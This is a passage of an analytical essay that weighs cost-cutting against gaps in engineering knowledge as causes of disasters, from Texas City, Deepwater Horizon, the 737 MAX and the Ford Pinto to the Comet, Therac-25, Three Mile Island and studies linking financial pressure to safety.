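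BP rejected the board's interpretation. In EHS Today's *CSB*, a trade magazine report, a spokesman said the company's own inquiry had not found budget decisions to be root causes. Some of the evidence supports BP. An industry benchmark showed Texas City spending more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, and its maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004. But much of that increase paid for repairs after breakdowns, as one would expect at a plant that had put off maintenance.

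BP also failed to recognise this danger. In 2003 a company study ranked the site's 80 greatest accident risks, and neither this unit nor its drum was among them. The industry's guide to relief systems listed 16 ways in which pressure could build up, but overfilling a tower was not one of them. The drum was also too small, so connecting it to a flare would have helped only if BP had enlarged the drum.

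Putting the trailers somewhere else was the cheapest remedy and would have saved all 15 lives. BP had chosen the spot mainly because it was convenient for contractors working across the road. Company rules required a closer analysis of any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit, but staff did not do it properly. The trailers were badly placed because of poor organisation, and cost had little to do with it.

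Texas City nevertheless does well on the four tests. Managers knew that the stacks were dangerous, had prices for the alternatives and turned them down to save money. Those decisions did not save BP money in the end, although cutting costs helped managers whose bonuses depended on each year's results. Replacing the stacks was evidently feasible, since BP promised after the explosion to remove every stack that handled flammable material at its five US refineries. By the explosion's 20th anniversary, the board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations, according to AIHA (2025), the industrial hygienists' association.

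### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Five years later BP was finishing an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico from a rented rig, the Deepwater Horizon. On 20 April 2010 the cement at the bottom of the well failed to hold back oil and gas. The crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed the leak, and gas reached the rig and exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, then failed to seal the well. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

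BP's Macondo well, which the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling, was about six weeks late and $58 million over budget, and each extra day cost roughly $1 million. BP had brought in a crew to test the cement, which would have taken around half a day and cost about $128,000, but sent the crew home on the morning of the accident. BP also used six centralizers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it, although a contractor had recommended 21 based on a computer model.

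The presidential commission that investigated the spill disagreed about how to describe such decisions. In November 2010 its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said he had found no instance of anyone consciously choosing money over safety. Members of Congress objected, and the next day the commission's two chairmen stressed the rush to finish the well and the lack of a safety culture. The commission wrote in its 2011 final report that many of the risky decisions had clearly saved the companies time and money, "whether purposeful or not". A joint inquiry by the Coast Guard and the offshore regulator went further and listed BP's cost- and time-saving decisions among the contributing causes.

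The details make Bartlit's position more plausible. BP's engineers had 15 more centralizers flown to the rig, but the team left them off, partly because fitting them would take ten hours and partly because the team mistakenly believed they were the wrong kind. Later evidence suggested that the gas had come up inside the pipe, in which case the extra centralizers would probably have made no difference. BP cancelled the cement test because its plan called for one only if fluid was lost during the cementing, and none had been. Misreading the pressure test didn't save anyone money. The crew saw high pressure where there should have been none, and accepted a colleague's mistaken explanation for it.

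But economic pressure can influence a decision without anyone consciously choosing money over safety. A team that is six weeks behind will find it easier to believe an explanation that lets the work continue. Nearly all the doubtful decisions here saved time, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. In 2014 the federal judge Carl Barbier found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the fault. He assigned 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to Halliburton, which had supplied the cement.

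By the four tests, this accident seems to have been caused by economic pressure combined with misjudgment. US law at the time normally capped a company's liability for economic damage from an offshore spill at $75 million, which might have encouraged BP to be careless about other people's losses. But the cap did not apply to cleanup costs or gross negligence, and BP waived it. The company eventually estimated that the spill cost it about $65 billion in total. Shortcuts that together saved ten days, or $10 million, would have been worth taking only if they raised the chance of such a disaster by less than 1 in 6,500.

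### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both planes were new Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both a faulty sensor made it seem that the nose was dangerously high. A program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

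Boeing had launched the MAX in 2011, after Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient version of the competing A320. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled in some manoeuvres, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle of the nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. A similar program on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker compared two sensors. Boeing therefore knew how to build the safer version, and after the crashes its fixes included making MCAS compare both sensors.

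Boeing had also promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if they did. In 2013 employees discussed the risk that describing MCAS as a new function would lead regulators to demand more training. Boeing later persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots had never heard of it before the first crash.

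After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that production pressure and Boeing's concealment of information from the FAA were among the main problems. The report also emphasised faulty technical assumptions. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and correct it within about four seconds. On that assumption a failure would not be catastrophic, so the rules allowed a single sensor. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

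It is hard to say how much of this was error and how much was economic pressure. Misjudging how quickly pilots would react was an engineering failure, and engineers could have made the same mistake on a plane with no rival. But simulator sessions might have exposed it, and Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid them. The reliance on a single sensor is weaker evidence of cost-cutting, because the plane already had a second one. Using both might still have cost money, though, since a system that compared them might have needed a new warning light and more training.

 

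After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing knew of the hazard by then, but it declined to ground the fleet while it worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, not counting lost orders. If pilots had needed simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest a few hundred million dollars at most. Avoiding the training to save money was therefore a disaster for the shareholders too. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, fared better than they did. He lost his job but left with about $62 million in pay and benefits.

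The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge if it paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of that money was compensation for airlines, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot and the only individual to stand trial. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. The Justice Department made a new deal worth $1.1 billion that required no guilty plea. In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request, though he said he disagreed with its decision.

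### The Ford Pinto and the memo

The Pinto case is more complicated than the usual story, in which Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than fixing the fuel tank.

In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car that had braked to about 30 miles per hour hit it from behind. The Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. A jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

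The appeal court upheld the reduced award. Its opinion, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), describes a rushed project to build a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The car's styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of crushable space and a row of bolts that could puncture it. In Ford's own tests, the tank leaked at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made it safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit Gray. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew all this and went ahead to save money.

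This is strong evidence on three of the four tests, but it is one-sided because an appeal court must resolve conflicts in the evidence in favour of the party that won at trial. Tamura did so openly.

The famous memo, a different document, valued a life at $200,000 and compared $49.5 million in benefits from preventing fires with $137 million in costs. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz showed that it had little to do with the Pinto. According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, the memo concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and did not discuss lawsuits. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who themselves put a value on human life. Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, adds that the memo covered American cars in general. The arithmetic confirms this, because its calculation used 12.5 million vehicles, while the 1978 Pinto recall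 covered about 1.4 million.

The jury did see another cost document, an engineers' report that Ford managers discussed in April 1971. The engineers recommended saving $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add protective linings or shields to fuel tanks. This is closer to the popular story, since it weighed savings against a known hazard. But the report covered many Ford models and concerned a proposed federal standard. The savings came from cars built for 1974 and 1975, so the delay could not have affected Gray's car, which Ford built in October 1971.

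Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites trial evidence from his article that there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 per million small cars generally. The Pinto's overall death rate in 1975 was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts. The AMC Gremlin's rate was lower than the Pinto's, according to the table from Schwartz that Automobile and American Life (2016) reproduces.

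Those figures cover all crashes, but the complaint was about rear-end fires. The Pinto did worse in those, with a rate of 2.74 for 1975 to 1980 against 2.24 for comparable cars. The comparison is rough. The Pinto looks worse because the other cars include the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, though its own figure is improved by later Pintos with better tanks.

The regulator counted 38 rear-end collisions from 1971 to 1977 in which a Pinto leaked fuel or caught fire. According to The Autopian, they led to 27 deaths, far fewer than the 500 that *Mother Jones* had claimed. Fitting the $15.30 changes to 1.4 million cars would have cost about $21 million, or nearly $800,000 for each of those deaths if the changes had prevented them all. That is four times the value regulators then put on a life. However, the count leaves out survivors with burns like Grimshaw's and all deaths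 after 1977. With those included, the changes might well have been worth the cost even at that value.

The criminal trial did not settle the matter either. Indiana prosecuted Ford over the 1978 deaths of three young women in a Pinto. The court moved the trial to another town because of local prejudice, after what the law professor Richard Epstein describes as a steady stream of publicity against the company. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980. The Center for Auto Safety, which had campaigned for a recall, points out that the judge kept the regulator's crash tests out of evidence. It also says six people died in Pinto fires after the recall was announced but before replacement parts were available.

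The Pinto had a weak fuel tank, and managers probably knew about it but left out cheap improvements. It is still a fair example of a company trading safety for money. The case does not support the stronger claim that the company decided to let customers burn because lawsuits were cheaper, since the document that made the Pinto famous does not record such a decision.

### Who expected to pay?

| Disaster | Hazard known? | Affordable remedy? | Declined to save money or time? | Where most of the cost fell |
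|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | Yes, in general terms | Yes, but it might only have slowed the leak | Probably | Residents and the Indian public |
| Texas City | Yes, though BP underrated it | Yes | Yes | BP, apart from the deaths and injuries |
| Deepwater Horizon | Partly | Yes | Often, though perhaps not knowingly | BP, apart from the deaths and injuries |
| 737 MAX | Some employees saw it | Yes | Partly, to avoid training | Boeing, apart from the deaths |
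| Ford Pinto | Yes, on the plaintiffs' evidence | Yes | Yes, on the plaintiffs' evidence | Drivers and passengers at first, then partly Ford |

Bhopal is the best example of a company's actions harming outsiders. The Pinto is a partial example, because buyers could not see that the tank was weak and so never agreed to the risk. Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX resulted from misjudgments that cost the firms far more than they saved. These last three cases support the view that economic pressure contributes to disasters, but they count against the claim that firms cut corners mainly because others will bear the losses, since BP and Boeing already stood to lose many times the price of the remedy.

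These five cases may still make cost-shifting look rarer than it is. Lawyers spend years extracting documents from companies like BP and Ford because those companies can pay damages. A small firm that goes bankrupt after poisoning a river has much less money to recover, so its memos are likely to stay unread.

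## Which accidents came from not knowing enough?

In all five of those corporate disasters, somebody had some warning of the danger. The best evidence for the engineering explanation comes from accidents in which the makers took safety seriously but missed the flaw because nobody yet understood how their design could fail.

### The Comet's windows

The British de Havilland Comet entered service in May 1952 as the first passenger jet. To carry a paying load far enough, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. Keeping the cabin comfortable at that height required a pressure difference across its skin about 50% greater than usual. The structure also had to be as light as possible.

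Every flight pressurized the Comet's cabin and then released the pressure. Repeated loading can crack metal that would easily bear the same load once, which engineers call *metal fatigue*. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how de Havilland tried to prevent this. British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage. De Havilland tested to twice the working pressure, and both the company and the board that set the rules believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue.

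By 1953 experts had begun to doubt that, so de Havilland took a test section of the cabin and pressurised it repeatedly. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles. The company expected each Comet to make about 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made only 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline withdrew its Comets while a committee looked for the cause. The committee thought fire was most likely, and worried about fatigue mainly in the wings. De Havilland made changes to cover what the chairman of the rule-setting board called "every possibility that imagination has suggested", and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

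Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of it to simulate flights. They used water because it hardly compresses. A cabin full of air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and after 1,830 simulated ones it failed at the corner of a window. The stress there was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that figure was an average over a few inches of skin.

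The company's own test section had lasted six times as long. The fatigue lives of two aircraft built to the same drawings can differ by a factor of nine or more, but a ninth of 18,000 flights is still 2,000, and the Naples aircraft had made 900. According to the American aviation regulator's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the main reason the section lasted longer was that de Havilland had already used it for strength tests. Those tests, at twice the working pressure, had stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet that carried passengers, so the company's extra precaution hid the flaw. In 1956 British regulators began to require fatigue tests on a cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

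If de Havilland had paid for a second test cabin, it would probably have cracked early and revealed the problem. This would not have been ruinous, since Farnborough began its tank tests about seven weeks after deciding on them. But the inquiry heard no suggestion that anyone had knowingly taken unnecessary risks. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the strength tests might have lengthened the test section's life, but he thought the margin was wide enough for the company to accept the results safely. The court found this reasonable "in the then state of knowledge". With a bigger budget, de Havilland might well have bought more of the tests it already trusted.

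Economic pressure more plausibly influenced the decision to resume flights. The minister's safety advisers admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation for the crash off Elba, yet recommended that the Comets return to normal service. The grounded Comets were earning nothing, and de Havilland had a lead over its rivals to protect. Waiting for more wreckage would have saved 21 lives. But in March the searchers expected to recover far less of the aircraft than they eventually did, so waiting would have seemed less useful then than it does now.

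### A cheaper bridge and an incomplete theory

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell down four months later in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. The collapse killed a dog in a stranded car but no people.

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had planned a deck stiffened by trusses 25 feet deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, one of the country's leading suspension bridge designers, proposed solid girders only eight feet deep, which cut the estimate to about $8 million, and his design was chosen.

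Moisseiff had a good theoretical reason to think the deck could be so slender. In a long suspension bridge, the weight of the deck and cables resists any force that would push them out of shape, so the deck needs less stiffness of its own. This was the best theory of the day, and it worked well for traffic and steady wind, but it left out how the deck's own movement affected the air around it. Once the Tacoma deck began to twist, each twist changed the force of the wind in a way that strengthened the next, until the deck broke apart. Experts investigating for the federal government found that the bridge had been strong enough for every steady load.

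The Tacoma Narrows collapse required both cost-cutting and an incomplete theory of wind. Moisseiff would not have made the deck so slender if he had had a better theory. The gap in the theory would probably have done no harm if the bridge had been built with Eldridge's deep trusses, since engineers have little chance to discover such a gap from a heavy, stiff bridge. The need to save money led to a design in which the error mattered, much as the need to carry a paying load led the Comet to fly at 35,000 feet.

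By the four tests, this is still mainly an engineering failure, because nobody rejected the deep trusses knowing that they guarded against twisting. Some of the missing knowledge had been forgotten. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, Virginia, in 1854, and Roebling had stiffened his Niagara bridge with such dangers in mind. The Tacoma deck also bounced visibly from the start, so the authorities hired an engineering professor, Burt Farquharson, to test a model. He suggested cutting holes in the girders or fitting curved plates to deflect the wind, but the bridge fell within days.

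### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The radiation machine's software had errors in how its parts shared information. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons while the machine was still adjusting its magnets. Only part of the program registered the correction, so the screen showed the right treatment but the machine fired a beam far too strong for it.

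An older model, the Therac-20, had related software errors but hurt nobody, because it had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped a dangerous beam. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25, relying on the computer to do the monitoring. The Therac-20's record is unusually good evidence that the missing safeguards would have worked.

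It is harder to say why AECL left out the hardware backup. Leveson and Turner write that companies do this because they think backups are not worth the expense, or because they trust software too much. They could not get detailed information about AECL's management, so they could not tell how much each motive mattered. The Canadian government owned AECL, so the company faced no pressure from private shareholders, but it could still have faced pressure to sell machines.

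AECL showed clear signs of trusting its software too much. One programmer wrote the software over several years and left little documentation. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and excluded any that remained. It gave no justification for its estimate of a 1 in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy. Ignorance is a poor excuse, because programmers in 1983 knew that tested software can contain errors. Leveson and Turner consider good basic software practice a minimum requirement, even though it cannot prevent every error.

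AECL was also slow to believe the reports. After the first overdose, in Georgia, its engineers told the hospital's physicist that what he suspected was impossible. After the second, in Ontario, they blamed a faulty switch. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked for extra hardware interlocks, and four of the six overdoses happened after that. In February 1986 AECL assured a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although the Georgia patient had already sued. Leveson and Turner report that the final repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software was doing.

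A company worried about lawsuits and sales might behave like this, but so might engineers who sincerely believed their probability of 1 in 100 billion. Three decades later, Leveson still found engineers who trusted software too much and hardware backups that were controlled by software, as she describes in *The Therac-25*.

### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

Better tests would probably have exposed the flaws in the Comet and the Therac-25. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Charles Perrow developed a theory about accidents that no practical amount of testing would reveal.

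The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A recently added light on the control panel was supposed to show whether this valve had closed, but it went out as soon as the control system signaled the valve to close, even if the valve stayed open. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, as they were trained to do, and more than half the core melted.

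In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

Perrow argues that such accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect one another in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot observe. *Tight coupling* means a failure spreads quickly and the system has no slack for stopping it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails people can understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill someone else can take the class. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow calls these accidents *normal* because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

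Designers cannot check every combination of parts that might fail together. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four, and a reactor has many thousands of parts.

Adding safeguards also adds parts that can fail. Dulac and colleagues, who dispute the theory, cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown.

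Economics played a part even at Three Mile Island. Perrow writes that American utilities scaled up a small naval reactor design to an unsafe level to get cheaper power, and that people throughout the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He argued that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. But production pressure can make such an accident happen much sooner by making each of the small failures more likely, just as lax upkeep made the hypothetical ferry's three safeguards more likely to fail.

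### Perrow changes his mind about Fukushima

Perrow thought that preventable failures of a single component were vastly more frequent than what he called normal accidents, and that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were all avoidable. He blamed production pressure, investigations that look no further than the operator, and the passing of risk to the public. He reports that one large reinsurance company found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by preventing fires. It cut its staff of property inspectors and pressed those who remained to sign up riskier buildings. The company's profits covered the extra losses, but the public faced more fires and explosions.

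The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 was a harder case for him. An earthquake sent a wave of 30 to 46 feet over a Japanese nuclear plant designed for one of 10.5 feet. The flood cut off the power that cooled the reactors. A former director of the plant said that "the thought of a tsunami never crossed my mind", which sounds like ignorance, but *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (Perrow, 2011) also reports that a member of parliament had raised the danger with the plant's owner, Tepco, at least 20 times in 2003. Protecting the backup generators would have made only a "trivial dent in profits".

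That November, *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) still presented the disaster as the kind of unpredictable cascade that complex systems produce. A year later, Tepco admitted that it had known of the warnings and chosen to ignore them. Perrow then wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl had been a normal accident. He argued that management failures had caused both accidents, and that complexity and tight coupling had made them worse.

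This is a significant concession, since Fukushima was the sort of disaster his theory seemed meant to explain. It also exposes a problem with his definition of a normal accident, which by then required that everyone had tried very hard to be safe. Investigators who look long enough can nearly always find someone who did not, so normal accidents will look rare under this definition even if complexity matters a great deal.

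### Is the theory too pessimistic?

Leveson thinks Perrow identified real dangers but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that his classification of industries does not match their accident records. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet airliners have a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Mining, which he considered fairly simple, has always been dangerous.

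Perrow predicted more *system* accidents in complex industries and expected mines to suffer mostly from ordinary component failures, so a high death rate in mining does not refute him. But testing his prediction requires measuring complexity without first looking at the accident record, and he conceded in a footnote that he might not have done that himself.

The other objection is that engineers have better ways to make systems safer than Perrow assumed. He thought they mainly add backups, which add complexity. Leveson and colleagues reply that backups are among the least effective and most expensive methods. Engineers can often remove the hazard, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. They can also loosen the coupling, as air traffic controllers do by keeping aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. And engineers can limit the damage from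 an accident without foreseeing every cause, since a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing what will sink it.

I find little in Perrow's work that defeats this argument.

Both sides also agree that complex, tightly coupled designs are popular partly because they are efficient. If a simpler reactor would be safer but produce more expensive electricity, choosing the complex one is an economic decision. That decision may lead to an accident even if nobody could have foreseen the details.

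### Does ignorance matter less as a technology ages?

These cases suggest a testable hypothesis that missing knowledge causes a larger share of accidents early in a technology's life, and economic pressure causes a larger share once engineers know the remedies. De Havilland misjudged how much its strength tests could distort a later fatigue test on the same cabin. After 1956 the rules required an unused cabin for the fatigue test, so a manufacturer that reused one would have been careless or saving money. At Texas City, BP was running old technology with well-known dangers. If the hypothesis is right, missing knowledge should cause a larger share of accidents with new technologies such as AI, whose makers still have large gaps in their knowledge.

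The age of a technology has to be measured from its latest important change. Suspension bridges were more than a century old when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1940, but a deck that slender was new. Hospitals had used accelerators for 35 years before the Therac-25 accidents, but had not relied so heavily on software for safety. If "early" just means "before anyone knew the remedy", it is true by definition that accidents caused by ignorance happen early. A fair test therefore has to count years in service and judge separately what engineers knew.

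Steamboat boilers in the nineteenth-century United States kept exploding for decades, so they offer a rough test of whether accidents came from not knowing enough. A federal count in 1848 listed about 230 explosions since 1816, with more than 2,500 deaths.

At first, people did not understand why boilers burst. Some thought that water touching red-hot iron gave off hydrogen, which then exploded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to heat and burst experimental boilers to find the cause. Its researchers rejected the hydrogen theory and showed that an ordinary build-up of steam pressure was enough to burst a boiler, especially if the water ran low and the metal overheated.

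But economic pressure was also present from the beginning. Crews weighted down safety valves to get more speed, and owners preferred high-pressure engines because they were light and cheap. Some remedies also came before the full explanation. In the 1820s, France required pressure tests and a second safety valve that the crew could not reach.

Congress passed a weak steamboat law in 1838 that required inspections without specifying how to carry them out and treated a burst boiler as evidence of the owner's negligence. Explosions continued. A much stricter law in 1852 required pressure tests, limited steam pressure, and set up a federal service to inspect boilers and license engineers. Deaths from explosions on passenger steamboats then fell.

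Engineers had known most of these remedies for at least fifteen years by then, so the delay fits the second half of the pattern. But the evidence is weak, because the number of boats and their steam pressures both rose before 1852, which would have caused more explosions even if owners had been no more careless. Licensing may also have taught engine-room crews what engineers already knew, so some of the improvement after 1852 may have come from better-informed crews rather than from overcoming owners' reluctance to pay.

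The worst explosion came later still, on the *Sultana* in April 1865. The captain found a leaking boiler at Vicksburg, but a proper repair would have taken several days, and he risked losing a very profitable load of freed Union prisoners to other boats. He accepted a quick patch and left with more than 2,000 people on a boat licensed for 376. The boilers exploded near Memphis, killing more than 1,100 people. The patch may not have been to blame, though. The *Sultana* had a newer type of boiler that was lighter and more efficient than the old kind, but its narrow tubes clogged easily with Mississippi mud. Owners on the lower river stopped using it after more explosions on other boats.

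## Do accidents rise with financial pressure or private ownership?

The captain of the *Sultana* feared losing business to other boats, but so did many captains whose boilers never exploded. Researchers have therefore compared the accident records of many airlines, factories, coal mines and nuclear reactors, and of railways before and after privatisation.

### Do poorer airlines have more accidents?

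Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, roughly the share of revenue left after running costs, with its accidents the following year. She used the earlier year's margin because an accident can itself wipe out profits. She counted an event as an accident if it killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft.

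A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents. At early-1980s accident rates, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

The link between airlines' profits and safety became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. The link therefore can't be explained entirely by good managers making some airlines both more profitable and safer than others. But a change of management at one airline could still affect both, even if profits themselves had no effect on safety.

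The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 14 to 19% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that big airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. But accidents were too rare to establish that large and small airlines differed. Minor incidents were more common and did show a clear difference, though some airlines may report them less honestly than others.

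A later study by Madsen found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Brigham Young University, which announced the results, airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's profits and its target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One possible reason is that an airline just short of its target can still reach it by cutting costs, while an airline far below can't and an airline far above doesn't need to.

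Rose's results imply that airlines in serious financial trouble are the most dangerous, while Madsen's imply that they are among the safest.

### Debt, cash and the analysts' forecast

Factory accidents are much more common than air crashes, which makes them easier to study. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces for 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical difference, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year. The average workplace had about four injuries a year for every 100 workers, so the increase amounts to one extra injury a year for about every 430 workers.

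Debt predicted later injuries, but injuries did not predict later debt, which suggests injuries were not causing the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. For example, a company's fast growth might lead it both to borrow and to hire inexperienced workers who get hurt.

They therefore looked at three events, unrelated to safety, that changed how much cash companies had. In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 the credit crisis hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due at the time. Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses. Injuries broadly fell when cash was plentiful and rose when it was short. The estimates imply that a typical rise in cash flow would cut injuries by 8 to 12%.

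The oil test is weak because it covers only 19 companies. But a hidden factor is unlikely to have produced similar results in three unrelated events, so together they are good evidence that shortage of money causes injuries. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety also gets worse after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain the power to demand cost cuts. An older study by Filer and Golbe found instead that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study's sample was small and that a company can make work more dangerous without breaking a rule.

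Pressure can also come from the stock market, even when a company has plenty of cash, because its share price tends to drop if its earnings fall short of analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used data on 868 companies from 2002 to 2011 to compare those that met or just beat the forecast with those that missed it or beat it comfortably. In the raw figures, reported in OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*, about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness in a year at companies that met or just beat the forecast, against one in 27 at the others.

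Companies that comfortably beat the forecast did not have the most injuries, as they should have if an unexpected rush of orders had raised both earnings and injuries. Caskey and Ozel also found that the extra injuries went with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in optional spending, which may show how they happened. In a university press release, *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (Magelssen, 2017), Ozel suggests that hurried employees may neglect safety procedures without meaning to. The managers' motive remains an inference because nobody observed their decisions.

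The effect was weaker where injury claims raised a company's insurance premiums more. This gives the cost-shifting claim some support, because managers apparently took fewer risks with workers when the company would have to pay for injuries.

Closer attention from analysts and shareholders is associated with fewer workplace injuries. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety in calls with investors. In a doctoral thesis, Zhang (2025) likewise links higher injury rates to distracted shareholders. Watchful investors may notice when a plant is badly run. Accidents seem more likely when managers are just short of a profit target.

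### How a profit-seeking owner can gain from safety

In the late 1990s, many American states began to open electricity generation to competition. Utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices, and some people feared that these companies would neglect safety to make money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the transfers, and found that safety improved at the transferred reactors. An earlier version of the study, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013), gives estimates of the change.

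| Measure | Change after the transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | 17% fewer |
| Fires | 46% fewer |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | 35% fewer |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | 25% lower |
| Average exposure per worker | 18% lower |

Hausman attributes this to how much money a reactor earns its owner while it is running. Reactors are expensive to build, but running one cost only about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 4.1 cents for the fossil-fuel plants it competed with. If those plants set the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn about $450,000 a day above its running costs, and its owner would lose that money every day it was shut.

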